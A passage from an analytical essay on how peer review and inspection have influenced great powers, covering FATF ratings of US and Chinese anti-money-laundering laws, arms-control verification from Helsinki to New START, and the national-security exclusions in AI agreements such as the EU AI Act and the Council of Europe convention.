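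Persistence still mattered after the reforms began. In a commentary published by the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe (1988), Orlov urged the West to applaud Gorbachev while pressing for more action. Zagorski thinks the Helsinki process influenced Soviet policy most between 1989 and 1991, when reformers quoted the Vienna document in parliament and in arguments with other ministries. Moscow's enthusiasm faded soon after the 1991 conference, and the Soviet Union collapsed that December. Activists had revived the Moscow Helsinki Group in 1989, but in January 2023, during the war in Ukraine, a Moscow court ordered it to dissolve.

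## FATF evaluations of the United States and China

In Vienna, Western governments got results once they could withhold a conference that Moscow wanted. FATF's main leverage is the threat of a public listing. FATF has never listed the United States or China, yet both changed their laws after it gave them failing ratings. The United States has since reversed most of its changes.

### How FATF grades a country

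FATF sets 40 recommendations on matters such as how banks identify customers, how police trace criminal money and how governments freeze terrorists' assets. Assessors rate a country's laws on each one as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. They also rate the country's results on 11 goals, called immediate outcomes, as high, substantial, moderate or low.

An evaluation usually takes more than a year, according to *FACT Sheets*, a guide from the FACT Coalition, a campaign group. The government sends information about its laws and enforcement, and the assessors then visit to question officials, police and private firms. FATF's members adopt the final report at a plenary meeting. A country with serious gaps goes into enhanced follow-up. It then reports back regularly and can ask FATF to raise individual ratings. FATF expects countries to fix most gaps in their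 laws within three years.

In a FATF evaluation, the country under review has to show that its system works. In 2018, Chinese officials gave assessors too little information to establish whether China was enforcing financial sanctions related to Iran. China received the lowest grade in that area, although gaps in its laws also counted against it. Secrecy can therefore lower a government's grade in a FATF evaluation, whereas it mostly protects the government under review in the UN's Universal Periodic Review.

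FATF keeps two public lists. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix their weaknesses under increased monitoring. FATF calls on other governments to take action over countries on the harsher list, which contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) tells American banks to take both lists into account. Banks may then check customers from a listed country more closely, charge them more or drop them, so a listing raises M, the material loss in the earlier inequality.

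No great power has been on either list in its present form. Russia was on an earlier blacklist from June 2000 to October 2002, despite its Security Council seat. The listing mattered to Russia because it was still recovering from its 1998 debt default and wanted to join FATF. It passed its first anti-money-laundering law in August 2001 and joined FATF in 2003.

### The American gap in company ownership

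A company's beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls it. Criminals can hide money behind a company if nobody records who that person is. FATF's *Summary of the Third Mutual Evaluation Report* (2006) rated the United States non-compliant on this point. The country had about 13 million active companies and similar legal entities, and FATF found that information about the owners of most of them was often minimal. Police had strong powers to demand records, but useful records often did not exist.

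Progress over the next decade was slow. In 2015 the International Monetary Fund warned that draft American rules might not fix all the problems FATF had found, according to the Tax Justice Network (2015).

FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures in the United States* (2016) again gave the country a failing rating on company ownership and rated its results in that area as low. Investigators could sometimes identify an owner, but the work was slow and expensive, and they were unlikely to do it for a foreign police force unless the case was a high priority. FATF's first recommendation was to require ownership information at the federal level.

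The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress attached to the annual defence bill for 2021, required companies to tell FinCEN who exercised substantial control over them or owned at least 25%. FinCEN would keep this information in a non-public database. The bill became law on 1 January 2021, after Congress overrode President Trump's veto, and reporting began three years later.

| Year | Rating of ownership law | Rating of results | Situation |
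|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Non-compliant | No separate grade | No general duty to report owners |
| 2016 | Non-compliant | Low | Still no general duty |
| 2024 | Largely compliant | Not reassessed | Most companies must report |
| 2026 | Partially compliant | Low | Domestic companies exempt |

FATF upgraded the United States in March 2024, less than three months after reporting began. According to FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2024), a Canadian police analyst did the assessment with support from FATF's secretariat, and they examined only the law. FATF therefore rewarded a legal change before anyone could know whether it helped to catch criminals.

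### FATF's part in the Corporate Transparency Act

Some evidence suggests that FATF influenced the law. FATF had identified the gap twice, and the Act closely followed its main recommendation. Congress also wrote in the Act that one purpose of the law was to bring the country into compliance with international anti-money-laundering standards.

But Congress passed the law fourteen years after the first failing grade. The grade was the same in 2006 and 2016, so it alone cannot explain the timing.

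Leaks are another possible cause. In April 2016 journalists published the Panama Papers, files from a Panamanian law firm that had set up shell companies for clients. The next month the Obama administration sent Congress a bill on company ownership, and the Treasury published a rule requiring banks to ask corporate customers who owned them. FATF's assessors had visited that January and February, so either the visit or the leak could explain the timing of the bill. Officials had already drafted the bank rule by 2015, so neither was its origin.

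Law enforcement agencies wanted the information for their own work. When FATF published its 2016 report, two senior Justice Department officials, Caldwell and McCord, used the failing grade to argue for the bill, which nobody had yet introduced in Congress. They complained in a department blog post that tracing the owners of anonymous companies took too much time and money.

Banks had a practical interest too. They hoped a government database would help them check the ownership information they had been required to collect since 2018, according to Sanneh (2026) in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*.

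Supporters also argued for the Act on security grounds. According to a legal bulletin on JD Supra, Iranian, Russian and North Korean actors had used shell companies, some of them American, to pay for weapons programmes and buy sensitive military equipment. This helps to explain why Congress could include the Act in a defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, and Trump vetoed this one over other provisions, so the override vote does not measure support for ownership reporting.

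FATF probably gave the law's supporters a shared description of the problem, a model solution and an embarrassing grade to quote. FATF is much less likely to have created the majority in Congress. Prosecutors, banks and security officials would have wanted the information even without FATF, but they might have found it harder to agree on what to ask for.

### The reversal

In October 2024, the Treasury expected FATF's assessors to visit in early 2026 and was pursuing reforms before then, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *FATF Completes Fourth Round of Mutual Evaluations* (2024). Trump returned to office in January 2025. That March, a year before the visit, the Treasury issued an interim rule that exempted all domestic companies from reporting their owners.

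FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026, after the assessors had left but before FATF adopted their report. Only some foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and only about their non-American owners, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). The administration went ahead at both stages despite the prospect of another poor rating.

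*FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) describes in detail the report that FATF published on 1 December 2026. The assessors compared the roughly 11,667 foreign companies expected to report each year with the 32 million companies that the original rule was meant to cover. They found that the United States had not shown that the narrower rule matched the risks. FATF rated results on company ownership low for the second time and lowered its rating of the law to partially compliant. FATF had tightened its ownership standard in 2022, which may explain some of the drop since 2024, but the assessors specifically criticised the new exemptions.

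The United States otherwise did well, with high or substantial results on nine of the 11 outcomes. The other low grade was for supervision of lawyers, accountants, estate agents and similar businesses. FATF put the country back into enhanced follow-up and gave it three years to make changes, including removing the exemption for US persons. The Treasury announced the report's adoption in November under a headline saying that FATF had recognised the effectiveness of the American system.

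The Act is still law, so a later administration could restore reporting with a new rule. But FinCEN plans to delete the information it holds on US persons, citing privacy and data security. It had received about 15 million reports from domestic companies before the interim rule, and many of these companies would have to file again if reporting were restored.

### China's grades and its new law

China passed its first anti-money-laundering law in October 2006 and became a full member of FATF in June 2007, the same month FATF adopted its first evaluation of the country. Membership was a benefit FATF could withhold, like the Moscow conference in the Helsinki case. The 2007 evaluation already found that China's rules barely applied to businesses outside finance.

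That gap remained when assessors returned in July 2018. FATF's evaluation report on China (2019) credits it with capable investigators and good coordination between agencies. But lawyers, estate agents and similar businesses had almost no effective duties or supervision, and officials had no reliable way to find out quickly who owned a company. Banks did not have to apply extra checks to China's own senior officials, even though corruption was a major source of illegal money. Asset freezes did not bind everyone, did not cover some kinds of assets and took too long. Fines averaged about 41 million yuan ($6 million) a year in a banking sector with assets of 252 trillion yuan.

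China then improved its ratings quickly. The later totals below appear in FATF's *China's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* (2022) and in its 2020 and 2021 notices of the same title.

| Year | Compliant | Largely compliant | Partially compliant | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| 2020 | 7 | 18 | 9 | 6 |
| 2021 | 9 | 22 | 3 | 6 |
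| 2022 | 9 | 22 | 5 | 4 |

In 2020 and 2021 FATF raised nine of China's ratings, including those on the money laundering offence, wire transfers and financial intelligence. Many of these changes concerned banks, police or the central bank, which the government could direct without bringing new professions under the rules. In 2022 FATF raised China from non-compliant to partially compliant on company ownership and on sanctions against weapons programmes. Three of the four remaining non-compliant ratings concerned non-financial businesses, and the fourth concerned trusts.

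By 2021 China had told FATF that it was amending its anti-money-laundering law, according to *FATF Releases Second Follow-up AML/CFT Report on China*, a notice from China's financial intelligence centre, CAMLMAC. The legislature passed the revision in November 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025. The revised law covers estate agents and dealers in precious metals, as well as lawyers and accountants when they handle certain transactions for clients. It also raises fines and requires every person and organisation in China to act against people on official sanctions lists. A separate rule, in force since November 2024, requires companies to report their beneficial owners to a register.

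These measures address several of the main failures FATF identified in 2019, which is good evidence that its review shaped the law. But the ratings in the table predate the law, so they don't show how well it works or whether FATF considers those gaps closed. China also had its own reasons to follow illegal money abroad. It told the assessors that it had recovered 8.64 billion yuan from more than 90 countries between 2014 and 2016, and corruption suspects had fled overseas.

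### How much faster a listed country moves

By comparison, FATF did put Monaco, a small financial centre, on its grey list in June 2024, after a European body in FATF's network adopted a critical evaluation of it in December 2022. Monaco came off the list on 30 October 2026, along with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. All four had strengthened their systems against financial crime, according to *Enhanced AML/CFT regimes lift Monaco, Bulgaria, Côte d’Ivoire and the DRC* (Prickett, 2026).

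| Country | Critical evaluation | Listed | Main result | Time from evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monaco | December 2022 | June 2024 | Removed from list, October 2026 | Under 4 years |
| China | February 2019 | No | New law in force, January 2025 | Almost 6 years |
| United States | June 2006 | No | Ownership reporting begins, January 2024 | 17½ years |

Algeria moved faster still. FATF listed it in October 2024 and removed it 20 months later, as FATF (2026) announced after its June plenary.

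The comparison is rough because the countries had different problems and Monaco has far fewer companies to register than the United States. It also leaves out listed countries that did not reform. Iran and North Korea have stayed on the harsher list for years, which shows that even severe financial pressure can fail against governments that expect little from the world's banks.

Power is not the only explanation for a slow response. Australia, a middle-sized power that FATF never listed, failed the three recommendations on non-financial businesses in 2015 and did not pass a law bringing lawyers, accountants and estate agents into its anti-money-laundering system until November 2024. This suggests that the threat of a listing matters more than a country's size.

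Great powers might still have an advantage if FATF were reluctant to list them. Under its published thresholds for the round that included China's 2019 evaluation, FATF would consider listing a country if it rated 20 or more recommendations partially compliant or worse, or if it graded nine outcomes moderate or low, with at least two of them low. China fell just short of both thresholds, with 18 weak recommendations and eight weak outcomes. One or two generous grades could have made the difference, but readers cannot tell from the published ratings whether any were generous.

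In 2016, the United States was rated weak on ten recommendations and three outcomes, far below both thresholds. The thresholds depend on the number of gaps, regardless of how much each one harms other countries. A very large financial centre can therefore leave a serious gap open for decades without being listed, as long as the rest of its system is strong.

### Why grades moved great powers, but only so far

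FATF asks for specific changes and decides for itself whether a country has made them. China could label German criticism in the UPR "accepted and already implemented" and count it as an acceptance, but it could not give itself a better FATF grade.

The reviews also helped agencies that wanted more power or information. Prosecutors and the Treasury in Washington, and the central bank in Beijing, could cite a bad grade when arguing with other parts of government. These agencies did not need public protest or independent courts to make their case, which may explain why the process also worked in China.

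The United States also had a strong interest in making other countries follow the standards. Its financial sanctions depend on foreign banks checking their customers, and thousands of financial institutions worldwide use its sanctions list. Refusing review would have weakened its case for pressing others to comply. China had an interest too, because it wanted foreign help recovering stolen money.

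This interest extended to security. In 2016 the United States earned the highest grade for investigating terrorist financing and for freezing the money of terrorists and weapons traffickers. Opening security work to foreign assessors would normally be risky, but the risk here was low because they judged laws, procedures and results rather than inspecting weapons or intelligence sources. The United States kept many of its risk assessments secret but published the national strategies based on them.

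Progress was slowest where reform imposed duties on people who had not sought it. Regulation of lawyers, accountants and estate agents remained a problem in the United States in all three evaluations from 2006 to 2026, and in China from 2007 until at least 2022. American privacy advocates and business owners also objected to ownership reporting. After the new administration sided with them, the agency that had built the ownership database began to dismantle it.

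FATF had little to threaten the administration with. Money Laundering Bulletin's *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* asked during the 2026 evaluation whether FATF would ever grey-list the country. Even if it did, few banks could do without the dollar, so the United States would probably suffer less material loss than Monaco.

### Russia: suspended but not listed

FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, and the suspension was still in force in late 2026, according to FATF (2026). Russia can no longer take part in FATF's decisions, but it still has to meet the standards and remains in FATF's regional group for Eurasia.

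Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to go beyond suspending Russia and blacklist it, without success. Suspension takes away Russia's seat, but by blacklisting it FATF would tell banks everywhere to treat Russian business as a special risk. FATF takes such decisions by consensus, so a few friendly governments can block a listing. Russia therefore needs far fewer supporters there than in the Human Rights Council, where a majority was enough to defeat it in an October 2022 vote.

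Power may not be the only reason FATF has not listed Russia. FATF's last evaluation of Russia, in 2019, was fairly favourable, so its grades gave little basis for a listing. Ukraine's supporters would have to argue that the war, sanctions evasion and Russia's dealings with Iran and North Korea had made those grades irrelevant. If FATF listed Russia on those grounds, other governments could more easily dismiss their own bad grades as political.

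## Military agreements: what review and inspection have achieved

FATF could grade American and Chinese efforts against terrorist financing without inspecting weapons. Arms agreements are a more direct test of whether peer pressure works in national security matters, because reviewers need facts that armed forces usually want to hide. Some of these agreements rely on voluntary forms that nobody checks, while others let foreign officers count the warheads on a missile.

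### Voluntary reports

In 1980 the UN General Assembly set up an annual report in which every member state can declare its military spending. In 2025, 66 of 193 states filed one, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026). The record is 81 states, for spending in 2001.

The United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025) shows that France was the only great power among the 62 states that had filed by July 2025. The United States, China and Russia, which had not filed, accounted for 51% of the world's military spending in 2025, according to Arab News' *Global military spending rises 2.9 percent despite US decline over Ukraine freeze*.

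The United States publishes its defence budget in great detail, so secrecy does not explain its absence. A more likely reason is that states face no consequences for leaving the form blank or filling it in badly. Kuwait and Liberia, for example, both have armed forces but filed the "nil" report meant for states with no military spending.

The UN's register of conventional arms gives better evidence of secrecy. Seventy states reported their arms imports and exports to it in 2023, according to Wezeman and Wezeman's *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures*. Russia was the only one of the ten largest exporters that did not report. But just 12 of the 70 reports listed the weapons a state already held, and four covered weapons bought from its own factories. States of every size were much more willing to disclose their arms trade,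 which the trading partner already knows about, than their own arsenals.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange annual declarations on subjects such as high-security laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks and biodefence programmes. Only 17 states filed in 1987, and fewer than half of members filed in any year before 2021 (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, *BWC confidence-building measures*, 2024). A record 113 states, about 60% of members, filed in 2024. Some of the rest may lack staff. At talks in August 2025, Bhutan's delegate said the main obstacle was a lack of resources rather than of political will (CBW Events, *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock*, 2025).

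The great powers generally file these declarations, but what they file may not be candid. Russia has consistently reported "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research. The U.S. State Department (2025) believes that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme and has never declared any of its defence ministry's sites. Russia denies having such a programme, and the declarations cannot settle the matter because nobody has the authority to check them. Governments had made public only 31 of the 104 declarations that Shearer and colleagues counted for 2023.

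Attempts to add stronger checks have failed. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol, arguing that it would endanger military and commercial secrets without catching cheats. France held a trial peer review of its own biological controls in 2013, but some governments at the 2025 talks opposed even mentioning such voluntary measures in the draft text. That December, Russia's procedural objections ended the members' annual meeting on the day it opened, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). Russia had raised the same objections in the previous two years.

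### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences

Under the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. The five great powers may keep theirs for the time being, but must negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament. About every five years, the members meet for four weeks to review how the treaty is working. They adopt a final document by consensus, so any member can block it.

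| Conference | Result |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Agreement on 13 steps towards disarmament |
| 2005 | No agreement on substance |
| 2010 | Agreement on a 64-point action plan |
| 2015 | Blocked by the United States, Britain and Canada over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2022 | Blocked by Russia over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied |
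| 2026 | No agreement, after a dispute between the United States and Iran |

At the 2026 NPT Review Conference, the American delegation insisted that the document criticise Iran's nuclear conduct. Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. Even without that dispute, the conference would have achieved little on disarmament. The draft mostly reaffirmed promises from 1995, 2000 and 2010, and the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) blamed the five nuclear powers for the lack of new ones. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) criticised their resistance to serious disarmament talks.

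States have not always acted on what they agreed at conferences either. The first of the 13 steps agreed in 2000 was to bring the treaty banning nuclear tests into force, but the United States and China have still not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000. The United States and Russia made nearly all of the cuts. Much of the reduction came around the end of the Cold War, when the two governments were cutting their arsenals through treaties and parallel announcements. China's arsenal has roughly doubled since 2019, although China has the same duty to disarm as the other two and attends the same conferences.

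The treaty's other members have accepted much closer scrutiny. They must let the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The State Department reported that only Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia had not brought the required inspection agreement into force by the end of 2024. This is some of the best available evidence on how smaller states respond to review of security matters, and it weakens the claim that all governments resist such review. But most of these states had no weapons programme to hide, and in return they gained access to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance about their neighbours. Iran, which had more at stake, repeatedly obstructed the inspectors.

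### Inspectors on Soviet territory

Soviet leaders had rejected on-site inspection for decades as a cover for spying, but they accepted it in September 1986 at the Stockholm conference, a specialist meeting that grew out of the Helsinki process. The 35 participants agreed to give 42 days' notice of any exercise involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. A state that doubted another's account could demand an inspection. The other state had no right to refuse and had to admit the inspectors within 36 hours, but no state had to accept more than three inspections a year.

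In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk under the Stockholm document, and Soviet officers soon inspected NATO exercises under the same rules. Western governments had criticised Soviet secrecy for years without getting inspectors in. Gorbachev wanted arms agreements with the West, and the document gave his armed forces access to NATO's exercises as well as opening their own to inspection.

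The Vienna Document, first agreed in 1990, added an annual exchange of data on forces and major weapons. It is only politically binding, like the declarations on biology, but according to Wezeman and Wezeman, 51 of the 57 participating states supplied their data in 2023. That year 46 also shared information on their military budgets, a far higher proportion than filed the UN's spending report. Many of these states are European, and European states also file more UN reports than others. But the exchange also has the advantages that each government learns about its neighbours' forces and that the data are not published.

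The system failed before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Earlier that month, Ukraine had used the Vienna Document to demand an explanation of the Russian troops massing near its border, but Russia did not take part in the consultations. Russia has not supplied its annual data since December 2021, and in 2024 it justified this by pointing out that several other states had stopped sharing theirs with Russia. At the end of 2024, Russia's official COVID-19 pause on inspections was still in place.

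States other than Russia also stopped cooperating. The State Department found that Armenia, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had failed to provide their data for 2024. Kyrgyzstan had sent none for ten years. Armenia cited its conflict with Azerbaijan, so a weak state that feels threatened may withhold military data for much the same reason as a strong one.

### Chemical weapons and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to declare and destroy their stockpiles under international inspection. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States nearly 28,000 tonnes. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitored the work at the destruction plants. Both countries missed the 2007 deadline and the extended deadline five years later. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States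 in July 2023.

This is the only arms agreement under which two great powers have destroyed an entire declared class of weapons with international inspection. Foreign criticism was probably not the main reason, because Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, and the two governments had agreed in 1990 to stop production and make deep cuts. Neither expected to need the weapons much, so the burden of complying (C) was mostly the money and time needed to destroy them safely.

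Inspectors can only confirm the destruction of what a state declares. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of using Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, to poison a former spy in Salisbury. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Russia denied responsibility.

Any member of the convention that suspects another of having undeclared weapons can request a challenge inspection of any site in that state. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote to stop it. The inspected state must admit the team to the site within 108 hours of its arrival in the country. Until then, inspectors can watch the exits to make it harder to remove evidence.

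Once inspectors are inside, managed access allows the inspected state to put away confidential papers, cover equipment and switch off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking samples for substances relevant to the convention, so that the test does not reveal what else the site makes. It may also let the inspectors into only some of the buildings, as long as the inspectors choose which ones. If the state keeps something hidden, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hid is unrelated to chemical weapons.

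A simple calculation shows what random choice achieves. Suppose a base has 40 buildings and two of them contain banned chemicals. If the inspectors choose 10, the chance that they miss both is

(30 × 29) / (40 × 39) = 0.56

Inspectors therefore have a 44% chance of finding at least one, even though the state keeps three-quarters of its buildings closed. If they choose 20, the chance rises to 76%. Managed access can create a substantial risk of discovery while keeping most of the site secret. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this widens the range of inspections both sides could accept.

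No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, and Britain did not do so even after the Salisbury poisoning. An accuser may have to reveal intelligence about where to look, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. Requesting an inspection also invites a request in return. The United States further weakened the procedure with a 1998 law allowing the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Managed access of this kind therefore remains untested against a great power suspected of cheating.

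### New START

The United States and Russia accepted the most detailed scrutiny of their nuclear forces under the New START treaty, which took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries exchanged full data twice a year and notified each other when they moved or changed weapons. Each could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. By early 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

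An inspection could include a form of managed access, in which the visiting team chose one missile at a base and the hosts exposed its front end. Covers over the warheads hid their design but let the inspectors count them and compare the number with the declaration. Both sides met the treaty's limits by the February 2018 deadline, even though relations had deteriorated badly after Russia annexed Crimea.

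Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but said Russia would keep to the treaty's limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications and cancelling the visas of Russian inspectors. The State Department said these steps were reversible and meant to bring Russia back into compliance. They failed because Russia's leaders now valued inspection less than the chance to pressure Washington over the war.

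Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026 without a formal deal. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake agreement to avoid drastic steps for six months. But Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official in charge of arms control, said he knew of no agreement to keep the limits, according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia* (2026).

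In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the United States and Russia were holding no arms control talks, and that Washington wanted a "better" agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin complained that negotiations should have started "yesterday" (*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). In November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but such a general statement does not restore limits or inspections.

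B, the benefit in the Helsinki case that a government gets only if it complies, was mainly the rival's restraint under New START. This helps to explain both the treaty's success and its collapse. In the earlier example of a great power's secret military programme, criticism was worth 1.35 and C was 10, so B would have to exceed 8.65 for the government to comply. Even if inspection made discovery certain, B would have to exceed 5.5. On these numbers, compliance depends mostly on how much each side wants the other's restraint, and if one side stops complying, the other loses most of its reason to continue.

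The record of these agreements broadly fits that account. Criticism alone has seldom led a great power to open its arsenal to outsiders or reduce it. Reciprocal inspection has achieved both while the two sides wanted a limit, but it has not kept them in an agreement after one of them stopped wanting a limit.

### Landmines: stigma without membership

American policy on landmines is a possible exception. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, which are designed to be set off by a person. Campaigners and middle-sized states such as Canada led the effort to create it. The United States, Russia and China never joined, so the United States took on no obligations under it and gained no inspection rights. Yet the United States has not used these mines on a significant scale since the 1991 Gulf War, and it stopped producing them in the 1990s. It also destroyed millions from its stockpile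 and became the world's largest funder of mine clearance.

Its official policy has been much less stable.

| Year | President | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Clinton | Aim to join the convention by 2006 if alternatives to mines are available |
| 2004 | George W. Bush | Drop that aim, but give up mines that do not deactivate themselves |
| 2014 | Obama | Ban use outside the Korean peninsula |
| 2020 | Trump | Lift the geographical limit |
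| 2022 | Biden | Restore it |
| 2024 | Biden | Send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine |

The stigma against mines probably contributed to this restraint, because successive governments adopted many of the convention's rules without being bound by them. But some of the pressure was domestic. Senator Patrick Leahy secured a ban on American mine exports in 1992, five years before the convention. Mines were also of limited use to an army that relied on air power and rapid movement, and they had injured its own soldiers. C was low, so even modest political consequences could make a difference.

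The war in Ukraine increased the military need for anti-personnel mines. In 2024 President Biden approved sending them to Ukraine to slow Russian infantry, although he had restored US limits on the mines two years earlier. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans the mines. Unlike the United States, these countries were full members of the convention, and they were far weaker militarily. But they too put military need ahead of the stigma attached to the mines once they feared an attack.

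## Security exclusions in AI agreements and laws

Arms agreements are meant to control weapons, so their reviewers can at least ask about weapons. Most AI agreements exclude military uses or do not mention them, so reviewers have no mandate to ask about those uses. This keeps q, the chance of criticism, low.

The main texts on civilian AI handle the subject as follows.

| Instrument | Binding? | What it leaves out | Who decides what counts as security | Duty that survives | Review of security uses |
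|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Yes | AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Governments, subject to the courts | None under the Act | None |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024), on national security | Yes, once ratified | Activities that protect a state's national security interests | The state itself | Respect international law and democratic processes | None required |
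| The same convention, on defence | Yes, once ratified | All matters of national defence | The state, in practice | None under the convention | None |
| UN resolutions on civilian AI (2024–25) | No | The military domain | Not stated | None | None |
| Seoul commitments by AI companies (2024) | No | Nothing stated | Not stated | Companies' promises on testing | None |
| OECD reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code (2025) | No | Nothing stated | Not stated | Companies' voluntary reports | None |
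| Paris Call (2026) | No | Nothing stated | Not stated | Promises on testing and alerts | None so far |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law in all 27 EU countries. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, does not affect member states' powers over national security. It also exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private contractor.

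*Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the preamble to the EU's AI Act, explains why the Act excludes military and national security uses. Under the EU's founding treaties, national security remains the responsibility of each member state, and international law already governs military activity. The recital's first sentence omits the word "exclusively", which appears in the Act's article on the exclusion, so read alone it would exclude more than the article does. Later sentences reduce this conflict. Under them, a company that sells a system for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, but an army can use that system for military purposes without following the Act's rules.

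The EU AI Act's security exclusion grew during the negotiations. In 2021 the European Commission proposed excluding only systems for exclusively military purposes, and member governments later added defence and national security. Slovenia chaired the governments' talks in late 2021, and its compromise text gave a rationale for the military exclusion, according to ECNL (2022), a group that campaigns on civic freedoms. ECNL noted that the EU treaties seem to treat "military" and "defence" as different things, so even "military", the narrower word, had no clear boundary. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* reports that negotiators settled the final wording in the last stage of their talks.

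EU governments may not be able to decide alone what the exclusion covers. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in cases about phone and internet data, that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. Verfassungsblog argues that such rulings and other laws might limit the exclusion's effect. It also says national security will be hard to separate from public security, which includes ordinary policing and falls under the Act. But a court can correct a government only if someone brings a case, and people rarely know that a secret system has affected them.

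### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it promise to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 3, a state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that it still respects "applicable" international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions and processes. The article also excludes national defence entirely. The European Commission (2025) attributes the defence exclusion to the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps the organisation out of defence.

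The remaining duty therefore covers an intelligence agency's surveillance software but not an army's targeting software. Armies are still bound by the law of war and by any human rights treaties their governments have joined.

The duty also adds little for intelligence agencies, since existing treaties already bound them. The word "applicable" still allows the American argument that a human rights treaty does not apply abroad. States must report on how they carry out the convention, but not on security activities they have chosen to leave out. A government can therefore break the condition without having its conduct reviewed under the convention.

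### The United Nations' two tracks

In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, its first resolution on AI. The United States led the drafting, and it covered only AI "in the non-military domain". The same limit applies to the two bodies the Assembly set up in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses research on the technology's risks and opportunities, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting of governments and others. Neither reviews individual states, even on civilian AI.

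*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes one set of efforts to address military AI and another to address the dangers that civilian AI poses to peace. This division is awkward because civilians and armies can use the same model.

Leaving out military uses does not guarantee agreement. On 25 November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian draft on AI and development by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft covered only non-military uses. The United States complained that it favoured particular technologies, and the EU complained that it was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before talks in that process had begun. EconoTimes reported no objections to the exclusion of military uses, which suggests that governments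 now take it for granted.

### Company promises and the Paris Call

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, leading developers agreed to test their most capable models for severe risks and to publish how they manage those risks. They may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details, but they should share more with trusted parties such as their home governments. The text does not exclude military uses, but it restricts them less than this suggests, because the promises come from companies, and a company's home government may also be its military customer.

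The G7 group of wealthy democracies agreed the Hiroshima code in 2023, and since 2025 the OECD has published companies' answers to a questionnaire on how they follow it. The companies describe their own practices, and no government has to explain how its army or intelligence services use a model.

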